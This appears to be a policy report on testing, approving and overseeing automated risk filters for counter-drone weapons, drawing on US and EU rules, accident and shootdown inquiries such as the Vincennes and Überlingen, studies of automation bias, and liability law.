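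Staged tests like the ones at White Sands partly solve the problem. Suppose an aircraft crosses the danger zone around the beam in one real engagement in 1,000, and the safety check stops the laser in all of 300 staged passes. That puts the check's failure rate at 1% or less, so the chance of firing with an aircraft in the way is at most about 1 in 100,000 per engagement. The Army can feasibly stage 300 passes, but to establish the same limit from ordinary shots it would need about 300,000 without a failure, which is impractical. The estimate depends on knowing how often aircraft cross the danger zone and on staging the passes realistically, with late or missing ADS-B signals and aircraft that approach from awkward angles.

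Developers should not put too much weight on a perfect score. One failure in 1,000 engagements, rather than none, raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from 0.3% to about 0.47%, and engineers can often find the cause and fix it. After the fix, the earlier results apply only to the parts of the system that the fix did not change.

An authority also cannot judge a filter only by its dangerous failures, because a filter that blocked everything would have none. Testers need one set of cases that the filter should block and another that it should clear, and they should report the errors in both. The Albuquerque shutdown counts as an error in the second set.

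### Testing the scores

A response-risk score needs a different kind of test because it gives a probability of harm rather than a yes or no. In the stadium example, the wreck had a 1.1% chance of landing in the stands after a two-second delay. Testers could mark out the position of the stands on an empty range, bring down 100 drones from the same height and at the same speed, and count how many land in the marked area.

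If the model's 1.1% is right, testers should expect about one event in a hundred drops, and they would see none about a third of the time. If the true chance were 5%, they would see none less than 1% of the time. A hundred drops would therefore reveal a large error but could not confirm the 1.1%. A simulation could provide the remaining evidence, as long as the testers had first checked it against enough real falls.

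Desert ranges are a poor substitute for a city, however. US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, has run counter-drone exercises called Falcon Peak since October 2024. The fourth took place in September 2026 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Brigadier General Jason Rueschhoff, the command's director of operations, said there was little interference from buildings or radars there. He said the next exercise would be the first in a dense urban setting and would focus on collateral damage, but he gave no date or city (Vincent, 2026, *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*).

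It makes sense to start learning to hit drones where misses do little harm, but the series has not yet included the conditions in which a ground-risk score matters most. An authority asked to approve a filter for the stadium this season would have to rely largely on simulations or require its own trials when the stadium is empty.

### Pressure for faster approval

The Pentagon wants approvals to take less time. A memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, dated 28 September and released on 2 October 2026, tells officials to treat delay in approving counter-drone systems as an operational risk. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

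| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Officials must give their reasons in writing and send them to Joint Interagency Task Force 401 |
| No decision within 30 days | The unit that made the request notifies the defense secretary's office |
| Weapons safety | No repeat review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk |
| Legal review | Generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information |
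| Permission to run on military networks | Days or weeks instead of months, for tested and validated systems |
| Limited approvals | Officials should use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals if tests support a low or manageable risk |

Safety reviewers will also share a common store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, kept by the task force, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). This could help with filters, since the Army and Navy could both use a good model of how a common drone falls.

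The rule against repeat safety reviews could let risky changes go unreviewed, because much of a filter's behaviour depends on its settings. Raising a limit on expected casualties from 0.001 to 0.01 would allow shots ten times as dangerous without a change to the code. Moving a laser from an empty stretch of border to a stadium would increase the danger even more. The memo's exception for material changes can cover both cases only if officials treat a new limit as a new configuration and a move to a crowded site as a new use.

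Hegseth's corrected counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The corrections mostly concern lawyers' roles. The earlier version gave a deputy general counsel a part in the legal work and in a review before fielding. The new version removes that role and sends completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain why.

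The task force exists to get counter-drone systems into use. It now receives the refusals, coordinates the safety reviews and forwards the legal reviews. This should make the process more consistent, but it also means that the organisation with the strongest interest in approval handles most of the paperwork.

The case for fast approval is strong. An Iranian drone killed six American service members at the start of the war with Iran, and in December 2023 drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia for several days without anyone stopping them. Repeating a review of an identical system for an identical use takes testers' time and teaches them little. The memo also leaves the systems' operating rules unchanged and does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

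A rough calculation can compare the deaths that extra testing might prevent with those that delay might allow. Suppose a stadium faces a 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill 10 people, and a new system would certainly stop it. A six-month delay then adds 0.05 expected deaths. One needless shot over full stands adds 0.1, using the earlier figures. Six months of extra testing is therefore justified if it has at least an even chance of preventing one such shot. That standard is demanding for a routine second review, but not for the first serious test of a filter used above a crowd.

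The duty to document refusals is harder to defend. An official who refuses approval must write down the reasons and send them to an organisation that wants the system in use. Newsroom America lists no matching duty for an official who approves. Approvals do leave some records, because other rules require test reports and legal reviews, but an official with doubts will still find it easier to approve than to refuse. The Pentagon will also collect a file of refusals that it can check for excessive caution, but it will have no equivalent file for checking whether approvals were hasty.

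Using the same form for approvals and refusals would fix most of this with little extra work. The official would name the tests that support the decision, the failure rate those tests allow and the conditions they covered. Reviewers could then use the forms a year later to find bad approvals as well as bad refusals.

Pettyjohn took a sensible middle position on the El Paso shot. She thought it appropriate for Pentagon officials to accept some risk in loosening the restrictions on counter-drone weapons, but objected that they were "accepting a lot of risk" by handing the weapons to someone else. Officials could approve a laser faster for trained air-defence crews without also speeding up approval for everyone who might borrow it.

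### The five-department memorandum

In November the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed a memorandum on testing and deploying counter-drone systems. They did not publish it, but *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) quotes their press release. According to the release, the FAA will "quickly review" proposed systems and assess their safety. If it finds unsafe conditions, it will provide the technical data and recommend ways to reduce the risk. If it still wants more protection, it can take its own measures, including restricting airspace.

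This arrangement should prevent another dispute from starting the way the El Paso one did, since the FAA would assess a laser before anyone fired it near an airport. It is less clear what happens if the FAA and the Pentagon still disagree. The press release doesn't mention any FAA power to block a system's use. It does mention the power to close airspace, which the FAA used over El Paso on 11 February. A regulator that can only recommend changes or ground flights may hesitate to do either, and grounding flights disrupts passengers' travel.

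The FBI's Devin Kowalski said that officials were planning for the worst possible use of a drone, such as carrying an explosive, biological or chemical payload, or a harmless object that panics a crowd. Worst-case planning is a good basis for deciding what equipment and training to buy, but it would be a bad way to set each drone's threat score, since almost any stray drone would then look worth shooting down. *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the counter-drone task force is seeking intelligence agencies' help with assessments of real threats. Those assessments could give filters a more realistic base rate for hostile drones, if the agencies are willing to share them with the people who set the thresholds.

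### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Separate rules apply to military weapons that can act partly on their own. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input.

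The directive also requires displays to be readily understandable to trained operators and to provide "transparent feedback on system status". The AMP-HEL's unexplained shutdown at White Sands seems inconsistent with that requirement, although the testers may have used different equipment or screens from the ones soldiers will get.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a system must be tested again after any change to how it operates, for example through machine learning. A filter that kept learning from new engagements would therefore need repeated retesting, while one with fixed rules would need it only when somebody changed the rules.

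The amount of review a weapon gets depends on who selects its targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defense secretary can waive this for urgent military need. Since the 2026 defense bill, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of any waiver.

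Most counter-drone weapons would avoid that senior review. A laser is exempt if its operator selects the drone. An autonomous gun that defends a base against fast or massed attacks is also exempt, provided an operator supervises it and it fires only at equipment, not people. A jammer can also be exempt because it is non-lethal. All of these still need ordinary testing and legal review. The exemptions make some sense, since a base under attack by 50 drones can't wait for a person to approve each shot. But they depend on the target being a machine and don't account for whether people are underneath it, which is what a ground-risk score measures.

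The directive covers only weapons. The military would test a filter inside a laser's fire-control system along with the laser, but it is less clear how the directive applies to software on a separate screen that recommends an effector. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for extending the directive's definition to software that commands weapons and can select and engage targets by itself. This would still exclude software whose suggestions need a person's approval. CSIS also proposes covering any military AI agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction, which would probably include such software.

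The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would similarly make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would be a sensible change for counter-drone work, because a bad recommendation that a hurried operator accepts does the same damage as a bad decision by the machine.

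On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Annual reviews are a good idea for a technology that changes this fast, but 90 days is short for rewriting the rules on testing, especially if officials also want to decide how much evidence is enough.

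The 2023 version leaves that question open. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as intended and assigns an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it contains no figures. An authority that wanted 95% confidence in a failure rate below 0.1% would need about 3,000 relevant trials without a failure. A developer can plan for that requirement, but under "sufficient confidence" one official could require 3,000 trials and another 30.

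The directive also binds only the Defense Department. It requires the armed services to certify that their operators have been trained in what a system can and can't do. That requirement did not clearly cover the border agents who borrowed the laser near El Paso.

### European rules for AI in aviation

European regulators are starting with rules for AI technology rather than for weapons. On 10 November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA says the specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should maintain aviation's current level of safety. The agency planned a three-month consultation and a second proposal in 2026 that would fit the general rules into the regulations for each part of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens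 consultation on AI in aviation*).

These rules are much more likely to affect air traffic tools than weapons, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. They could well apply to a program that suggests reroutes to controllers. A police jammer at a stadium is not aviation equipment in the usual sense, so its AI may fall under other parts of EU law.

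EASA sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists three levels, each with two parts:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Assists people |
| 1B | Helps people to think through a decision |
| 2A | Cooperates with people |
| 2B | Collaborates with people |
| 3A | Decides or acts, but people can override it |
| 3B | Decides or acts, and people cannot override it |

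A tool that suggests a reroute and leaves the choice to the controller would be at level 1B. An AI-based filter that could block the reroute would arguably be at level 3A, even though its purpose is to make the tool safer. EASA set out to build the new rules on its existing guidance for levels 1 and 2, so a developer could find clear instructions for the tool but very little for the filter.

Developers might try to avoid the problem by having the filter remove bad suggestions before the controller sees them. Such a filter may belong at level 3B because controllers can't override a block they don't know about, even though the system would look like a level 1 assistant that shows only safe reroutes. A visible warning would be easier to approve and would let the controller notice when the filter is wrong.

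## When do operators follow or override the system, and with what results?

A visible warning is useful only if people respond to it sensibly. An operator can act despite a block or warning, refuse a cleared recommendation, or follow the system's advice, and each choice can be right or wrong. Inquiries into accidents and shootdowns provide examples of all six outcomes, although none of the systems involved was a risk-scoring filter.

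| Decision | Case where it was right | Case where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act despite a warning | Qantas Flight 72, 2008: pilots flew on despite false stall and overspeed warnings | Sukhoi Superjet demonstration flight, 2012: the captain switched off a terrain warning and hit a mountain |
| Refuse a recommendation | USS Vincennes, 1988: the captain at first declined to fire when his adviser asked him to | Überlingen, 2002: a crew descended when its collision-avoidance system advised a climb |
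| Follow the system | Two airliners under Swiss control: one reported an advisory to climb, the other an advisory to descend | Patriot, 2003: crews fired at allied aircraft that the software had classified as missiles |

The Qantas pilots had good evidence that the warnings were unreliable, because an aircraft can't fly too slowly and too fast at once. The Superjet's captain only assumed that the terrain database was wrong, and all 45 people on board died.

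### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong reports

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the decision. The ship's Aegis combat system had accurately tracked the airliner, which was climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. The crew had to identify the type of aircraft themselves because Aegis could not.

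The crew decided the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator had briefly picked up a military code. It may have come from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left, because his equipment did not automatically follow the selected target. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of him. The large displays the captain relied on could not show altitude.

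The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire just over seven minutes after the aircraft was detected. He knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and had less than a minute for the final decision. He had already refused his adviser's request to fire at 20 nautical miles, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. That refusal was right, but the extra time didn't help because nobody used it to check the aircraft's altitude. Another American ship, USS Sides, identified the aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

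Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought a correct report probably would not have settled the issue, since an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view is more convincing, because an airliner that has just taken off would be expected to climb steadily, and the crew had told the captain that the aircraft was descending.

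The crew of the Vincennes trusted one another's reports over correct data, although the case is often cited as one of people trusting a machine too much. Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested the explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. Operators could reject a filter's correct score on a side screen for the same reason.

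### Patriot: trusting a wrong classification

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system made nearly the opposite mistake. The software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crews fired at both, and three airmen died. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators' screens showed the computers' conclusions as icons. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the crew had about one minute to decide and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

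An official advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The equipment meant to recognise friendly aircraft by their coded replies also performed very poorly.

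The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. For an operator who has just received a recommendation to fire, that figure is more useful than the rate per sortie, which was only about one in 20,500.

Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army research report, that earlier tests had shown Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The operators' training relied on routine drills and did not include those findings. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

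Operators needed to know which classifications were unreliable and what they could check in a minute. General distrust of the system would have been a poor remedy. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, so a crew that routinely refused to fire could have let missiles through.

### Überlingen: two instructions at once

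The crews at Überlingen had even less time. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were on crossing paths at the same height over southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators at the BFU, gives the timing to the second.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, alerts both crews to traffic |
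| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev starts descending |
| 34 | The Boeing's crew switches off the autopilot and starts descending |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS is advising a climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
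| 13 | The Boeing's crew tells the controller that it is descending on TCAS advice |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster; the copilot points this out |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's crew was wrong to refuse the advisory, but the mistake is understandable. The controller had spoken to them before the advisory came. He then told them about traffic to their right, although the Boeing was on their left. One of them had seen the other aircraft, and the navigator thought it would pass beneath them. The official rules on whether to obey TCAS or the controller were incomplete and partly contradictory.

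The Boeing's crew followed its advisory and also died. Because TCAS coordinates its advice so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, a crew that does the opposite can make the other crew's correct response dangerous. *Schlussbericht BER1315/HLX3680*, an official Swiss report by the Büro für Flugunfalluntersuchungen, describes another encounter in which one crew reported an advisory to climb and the other said it was descending on TCAS advice. Their paths crossed 14 seconds later without a collision.

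The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) now states clearly that the advisory takes priority over the controller's instructions, but crews don't always follow a clear rule. In a Swiss incident whose final report came out in 2013, one crew followed its advisory at first, then went back to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft passed within 50 ft of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

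### The Gettysburg: when a safety check fails silently

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The Navy published its inquiry a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew mistook the jets for Houthi cruise missiles, and that the people on watch did not know the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been failing. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) lists over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology among the findings.

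Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that operators had tagged both jets as "unknown". The ship fired two missiles within about a minute, and calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The officer watching the battle for the strike group gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report. A third jet was also a target, but the ship did not fire at it.

There may also have been a hard limit that failed. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the inquiry's release, retired cruiser captain Kevin Eyer says that the ship's missile system automatically challenges a target and won't fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. He attributes the failure partly to software faults that delayed such replies, and says that nobody had told the crew about the faults. His sources are unnamed, so this is weaker evidence than the inquiry. But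 if only a friendly reply can block a shot, a broken receiver removes the protection without anyone noticing, whether or not that happened here. A filter should treat a broken receiver as an unknown, like a failed database query, and warn the operator before the shooting starts.

The Navy's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), emphasises human causes: a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning crew members who speak up and insist. Equipment and crew probably both contributed, because better equipment might have prevented the mistake and a more assertive crew might have caught it.

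The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 is less informative so far. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites reports that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles while responding to Iranian drones. US officials had not confirmed this, and the reports don't describe what the pilot saw or what any software recommended.

### How often pilots follow collision-avoidance advice

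Accidents don't show how often people disregard advice. The best figures on this come from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used radar data from nine million flight hours over core European airspace to check how pilots responded to TCAS advisories. Pilots followed only 38% of the advisories correctly. In 58% of cases, they flew in the opposite direction or did not follow the advice.

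The controllers' federation IFATCA reports that 34% of pilots responded in the opposite direction, which leaves about 24% who did too little or nothing. Pilots complied with clear orders to climb or descend no more often than with the rest. According to FlightGlobal, compliance with these orders never exceeded 30%, and about half the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed.

If two crews responded independently at the overall rates, both would follow their advisories in only 14% of encounters. In 26%, one crew would follow and the other would do the opposite, as at Überlingen. In practice, the responses aren't fully independent, and sometimes only one aircraft receives an advisory. Most such encounters end safely because many advisories are unnecessary. Eurocontrol said the study could not directly determine whether the wrong responses had reduced safety.

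The figure also depends on how strictly compliance is defined, since a pilot who accepts the advice but climbs too slowly fails the radar test. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, although pilots still weren't flying almost a third of advisories correctly. Pilots' own reports suggest that they follow all but about 11% of advisories. The radar figure is a more reliable measure of what the aircraft did, but the pilots' reports may be closer to how often they deliberately refused.

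Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found that some aircraft fly in Europe every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic alerts, so their crews receive no advice to follow or override. Testers of a counter-drone filter should therefore count the hours when operators have switched it off or muted it, as well as the warnings they override.

Gaps in training seem to be part of the reason pilots don't follow TCAS advisories. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5% of the pilots involved in such cases had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Training covered the more demanding advisories, such as those to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

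### Experiments on accepting advice

Experiments can show whether people reject advice because it is bad or because they dislike it. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) gave 16 air traffic controllers simulated conflicts to solve, along with suggested solutions. The suggestions were disguised replays of either the controller's own earlier solutions or a colleague's different but workable ones, but the controllers believed they came from a computer. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly, though they still rejected some of them.

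All the advice in that experiment was safe, so a low acceptance rate did not mean the advice was poor. Developers who try to raise acceptance may end up with a tool that only suggests what controllers would have done anyway. Such a tool could be pleasant to use but of little help in an unusual conflict, where the usual solution may be wrong.

Operators can also rely on a system too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with or without advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants also responded differently when told that the adviser was highly competent or still being tested.

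The participants were members of the public doing an online task with no lives at stake, and public experience of AI has grown greatly since the study. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with short courses that teach operators what a filter does but give them no practice in recognising its mistakes.

Newer work with military staff has not tested whether operators follow or override AI suggestions. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave a ten-question test on identifying electronic equipment to four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and to an AI system. Both scored 8 out of 10, but the AI took 7.1 minutes while the analysts averaged 26.5. The analysts did not use the AI, so the study can't show whether they would have accepted its two wrong answers.

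### What false alarms do to trust

People who receive many false alarms learn to ignore them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants in a laboratory study roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so if half the alarms were real, they responded to about half.

This can ruin a filter that detects danger well. Suppose it checks 1,000 suggested shots, of which 10 are dangerous. It warns about 9 of those, but also about 5% of the 990 safe ones:

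$$\text{share of warnings that are right} = \frac{9}{9 + 0.05 \times 990} \approx 15\%$$

If operators heed 15% of the warnings and can't tell which are real, they stop an average of 1.4 of the 9 dangerous shots the filter flags. If the developer cuts false warnings from 5% to 0.5% of safe shots, about 65% of warnings are right. Operators who then heed 65% of warnings stop an average of 5.8 dangerous shots, about four times as many, even though the filter detects no more of them than before.

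False alarms may also explain some of the poor compliance with TCAS. In the American data described earlier, more than half of the alerts involved aircraft passing each other under normal visual procedures. A pilot who can see the other aircraft may reasonably think the advice is unnecessary and will usually be right, but the Tupolev's crew had also seen the Boeing before the two collided.

Operators who have seen a system work correctly hundreds of times may stop checking it, as the Patriot crews' training encouraged them to do. Reducing false alarms is still worthwhile, but as errors become rarer, operators need drills in which the system makes mistakes without warning. Both US Army researchers and the Defense Science Board recommended more demanding training after the Patriot shootdowns.

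### What should the operator see?

At the stadium, every extra step on the screen takes some of the officer's 7.5 seconds and makes the shot more dangerous. The delays below are assumptions, since the real ones would depend on the layout and the officer's training. The expected casualties come from the earlier model of where the wreck would fall.

| Interface choice | Assumed delay | Expected casualties from the shot |
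|---|---|---|
| No extra step | 0 seconds | 0.00015 |
| Show only the score | 1 second | 0.0002 |
| Add a short reason or a range of uncertainty | 2 seconds | 0.0012 |
| Make the officer choose a reason for an override | 3 seconds | 0.010 |
| Ask a second person to approve | 5 seconds | 0.076 |
| Block with no override | None | No shot, but the drone keeps flying |

The score is quick to read, but the officer can't check it. If the filter shows 0.02 over an empty car park, the officer can't tell whether it has detected a crowd or lost its camera feed. A short reason is usually worth the extra second it takes to read. An officer can confirm or reject "crowd in car park" by looking, and "crowd count missing" calls for a different response.

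The Vincennes inquiry supports this approach. Crowe recommended that designers separate crucial information from the rest and consider adding a simple "ascending" or "descending" to the large displays. But better displays don't always change behaviour. In the simulator study *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully with the advisories in 68% of runs. Changes to the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance, but a training programme improved it.

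Uncertainty is harder to show well. A range of 0.01 to 1 expected deaths may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but an officer can't do much with it in two seconds. A warning that identifies the unknown that matters most to the decision would be more useful. A confidence percentage that nobody has checked against real results could do harm, because a precise number may look more reliable than it is.

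Requiring officers to give a reason for an override makes later review easier, but it also makes agreeing with the filter less work than disagreeing. Over time, that could push officers towards accepting bad clearances as well as good blocks. It would be better to let the officer act at once and give the reason afterwards. That explanation shouldn't rely on memory alone. The Vincennes witnesses' recollections differed so much from the data tapes that the investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist. The system should automatically save the screen, the sensor data and the officer's voice, and the officer should explain the decision soon afterwards while consulting that record.

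A second approver helps only if that person has independent information. If two people each miss 10% of bad shots and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. If the second relies on the first person's description, they still miss almost 10%. On the Vincennes, the captain told the second approver, the regional commander, that an Iranian F-14 was approaching, and the commander agreed to the plan to fire, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. At a stadium, a second officer watching a separate camera could provide independent information, but should start watching before the filter makes a suggestion. A supervisor who first hears about the drone over the radio would mostly delay the decision.

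A block that nobody can override prevents hurried mistakes, but nobody can correct it when it is wrong. It suits cases where the filter has better information than the officer and a false block does little harm, such as a laser pointing at a tracked airliner when another effector is available. It is a poor choice for a ground-risk score based on a stale crowd count. On the earlier figures, a false block leads to 0.1 expected deaths, more than any of the delayed shots in the table.

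Airbus fitted its A380 and A350 with technology that follows a TCAS advisory without any action by the pilot, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. In Pritchett and Fleming's study, an automatic response increased full compliance overall, but it greatly reduced the share of time in compliance for one difficult advisory, to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

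Copying this for shooting down drones would be a mistake. An unnecessary climb usually uses a little of an airliner's time and fuel, and the pilot can return to the original height, but nobody can undo a shot that drops a harmless drone on a crowd. At the stadium, it is safer to use automation to stop a response that has become dangerous, for example by cancelling a shot once the drone is close enough for its wreckage to reach the stands. Even then, the officer needs to know immediately that the filter has cancelled the shot, because the drone is still coming.

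## Who is accountable when the score is wrong or the system is overridden?

The officer's decision at the stadium can end badly in four ways. If the filter clears the shot, the officer may fire and hurt bystanders, or may hold fire and the drone may attack the crowd. If the filter blocks the shot, the officer may override the block and hurt somebody, or may obey it and the attack may succeed.

The officer may have to answer for the result, and so may the commander who gave the orders, the approving authority that accepted the thresholds, the developer who wrote the software, and the state that allowed them all to operate. Answering can mean paying compensation, facing punishment or explaining what happened. The party that pays compensation is often not the one most at fault.

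| | Cleared shot hurts bystanders | Cleared shot refused, attack succeeds | Block overridden, bystanders hurt | Block obeyed, attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Could the officer see that the score was wrong? | Was the doubt reasonable at the time? | Did the officer have evidence against the block? | Could the officer override it in time? |
| Commander | Did orders treat a clearance as an order to fire? | Did training cover when to refuse? | Did the unit routinely ignore blocks? | Did orders discourage overrides? |
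| Approving authority | Did the tests include crowds? | Did it accept too many false alarms? | Did it accept too many false blocks? | Did it weigh the danger of not firing? |
| Developer | Was the score wrong, and why? | Did the screen show why the drone looked hostile? | Did the screen show the reason for the block? | Did a fault cause the block? |
| State | Will it compensate the victims? | Did it know of the threat in advance? | Does it still pay if the officer broke the rules? | Did it provide any other defence? |

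### A cleared shot hurts bystanders

Suppose the match has just ended and the filter is using an old crowd count. It scores a shot over the car park at 0.00015 expected deaths, when the right figure is 0.02 because people are coming out of the exits. The officer fires, and the falling wreckage kills a spectator.

The officer had good reason to rely on the clearance if the exits were out of sight, since nobody can recalculate expected casualties in a few seconds, but the clearance is a poor excuse if the officer was looking at a full car park. A commander who had told officers to fire whenever the filter showed green would deserve more of the blame than the officers who obeyed. Such an order would also conflict with the US police rule.

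An American family's chance of compensation depends on who fired. A federal civil rights claim against local police would probably fail. In *County of Sacramento v. Lewis* (1998), a case about a fatal police chase, the Supreme Court held that a death in a fast-moving emergency violates the constitutional right to due process only if the officers meant to cause harm. An honest mistake about a crowd doesn't meet that standard. The family would need to rely on state law, which often limits claims against the police.

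If federal agents fired, the family could turn to the Federal Tort Claims Act, which generally allows people to sue the US government for its employees' negligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*. One exception protects decisions that involve official discretion, even if the official abused it. Choosing a threshold means trading the safety of bystanders against the ability to stop a drone, a judgement of the kind this exception protects. An authority that weighed the risks and chose a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.001 would therefore probably be safe from a lawsuit, even if it chose badly.

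A technician who meant to enter 0.001 and typed 0.01 made no such judgement, so the exception probably wouldn't apply. The exception also doesn't cover officials who break a mandatory rule, as the Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). An agency that writes an exact limit into an approval is therefore easier to sue when its staff exceed it than one that only tells them to be careful.

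Another exception covers combat activities "during time of war". The Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992) applied it to the Vincennes. Relatives of some of those killed on the Iranian airliner had sued the government for negligence and the makers of the Aegis combat system for defective design. Although Congress had not declared war on Iran, the court held that "time of war" includes an organised series of hostile encounters, on a significant scale, with another nation's armed forces, if the executive branch has deliberately decided to engage in them.

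The Ninth Circuit gave three reasons why Congress would not want negligence claims in such conditions. Fear of lawsuits could make troops too cautious. War also produces countless innocent victims, so it would make little sense to compensate only the few hurt by American forces' negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for harm they caused while protecting their own lives. It therefore didn't matter whether the crew had acted carefully.

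Those reasons are weak at a stadium, where the authorities want the officer to be cautious about the crowd and a falling drone would leave few victims, all easy to identify. They are also weak at the Mexican border, because drug cartels are not another nation's armed forces. The wartime exception probably wouldn't protect the government if a laser shot there hurt a bystander, although the exception for discretion might.

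Compensation can also come without a court ruling. In a separate opinion in the same case, Judge Andrew Kleinfeld noted that the United States had paid the passengers' estates but had deliberately not acknowledged any wrongdoing. The payment helps the families but does little to establish what went wrong.

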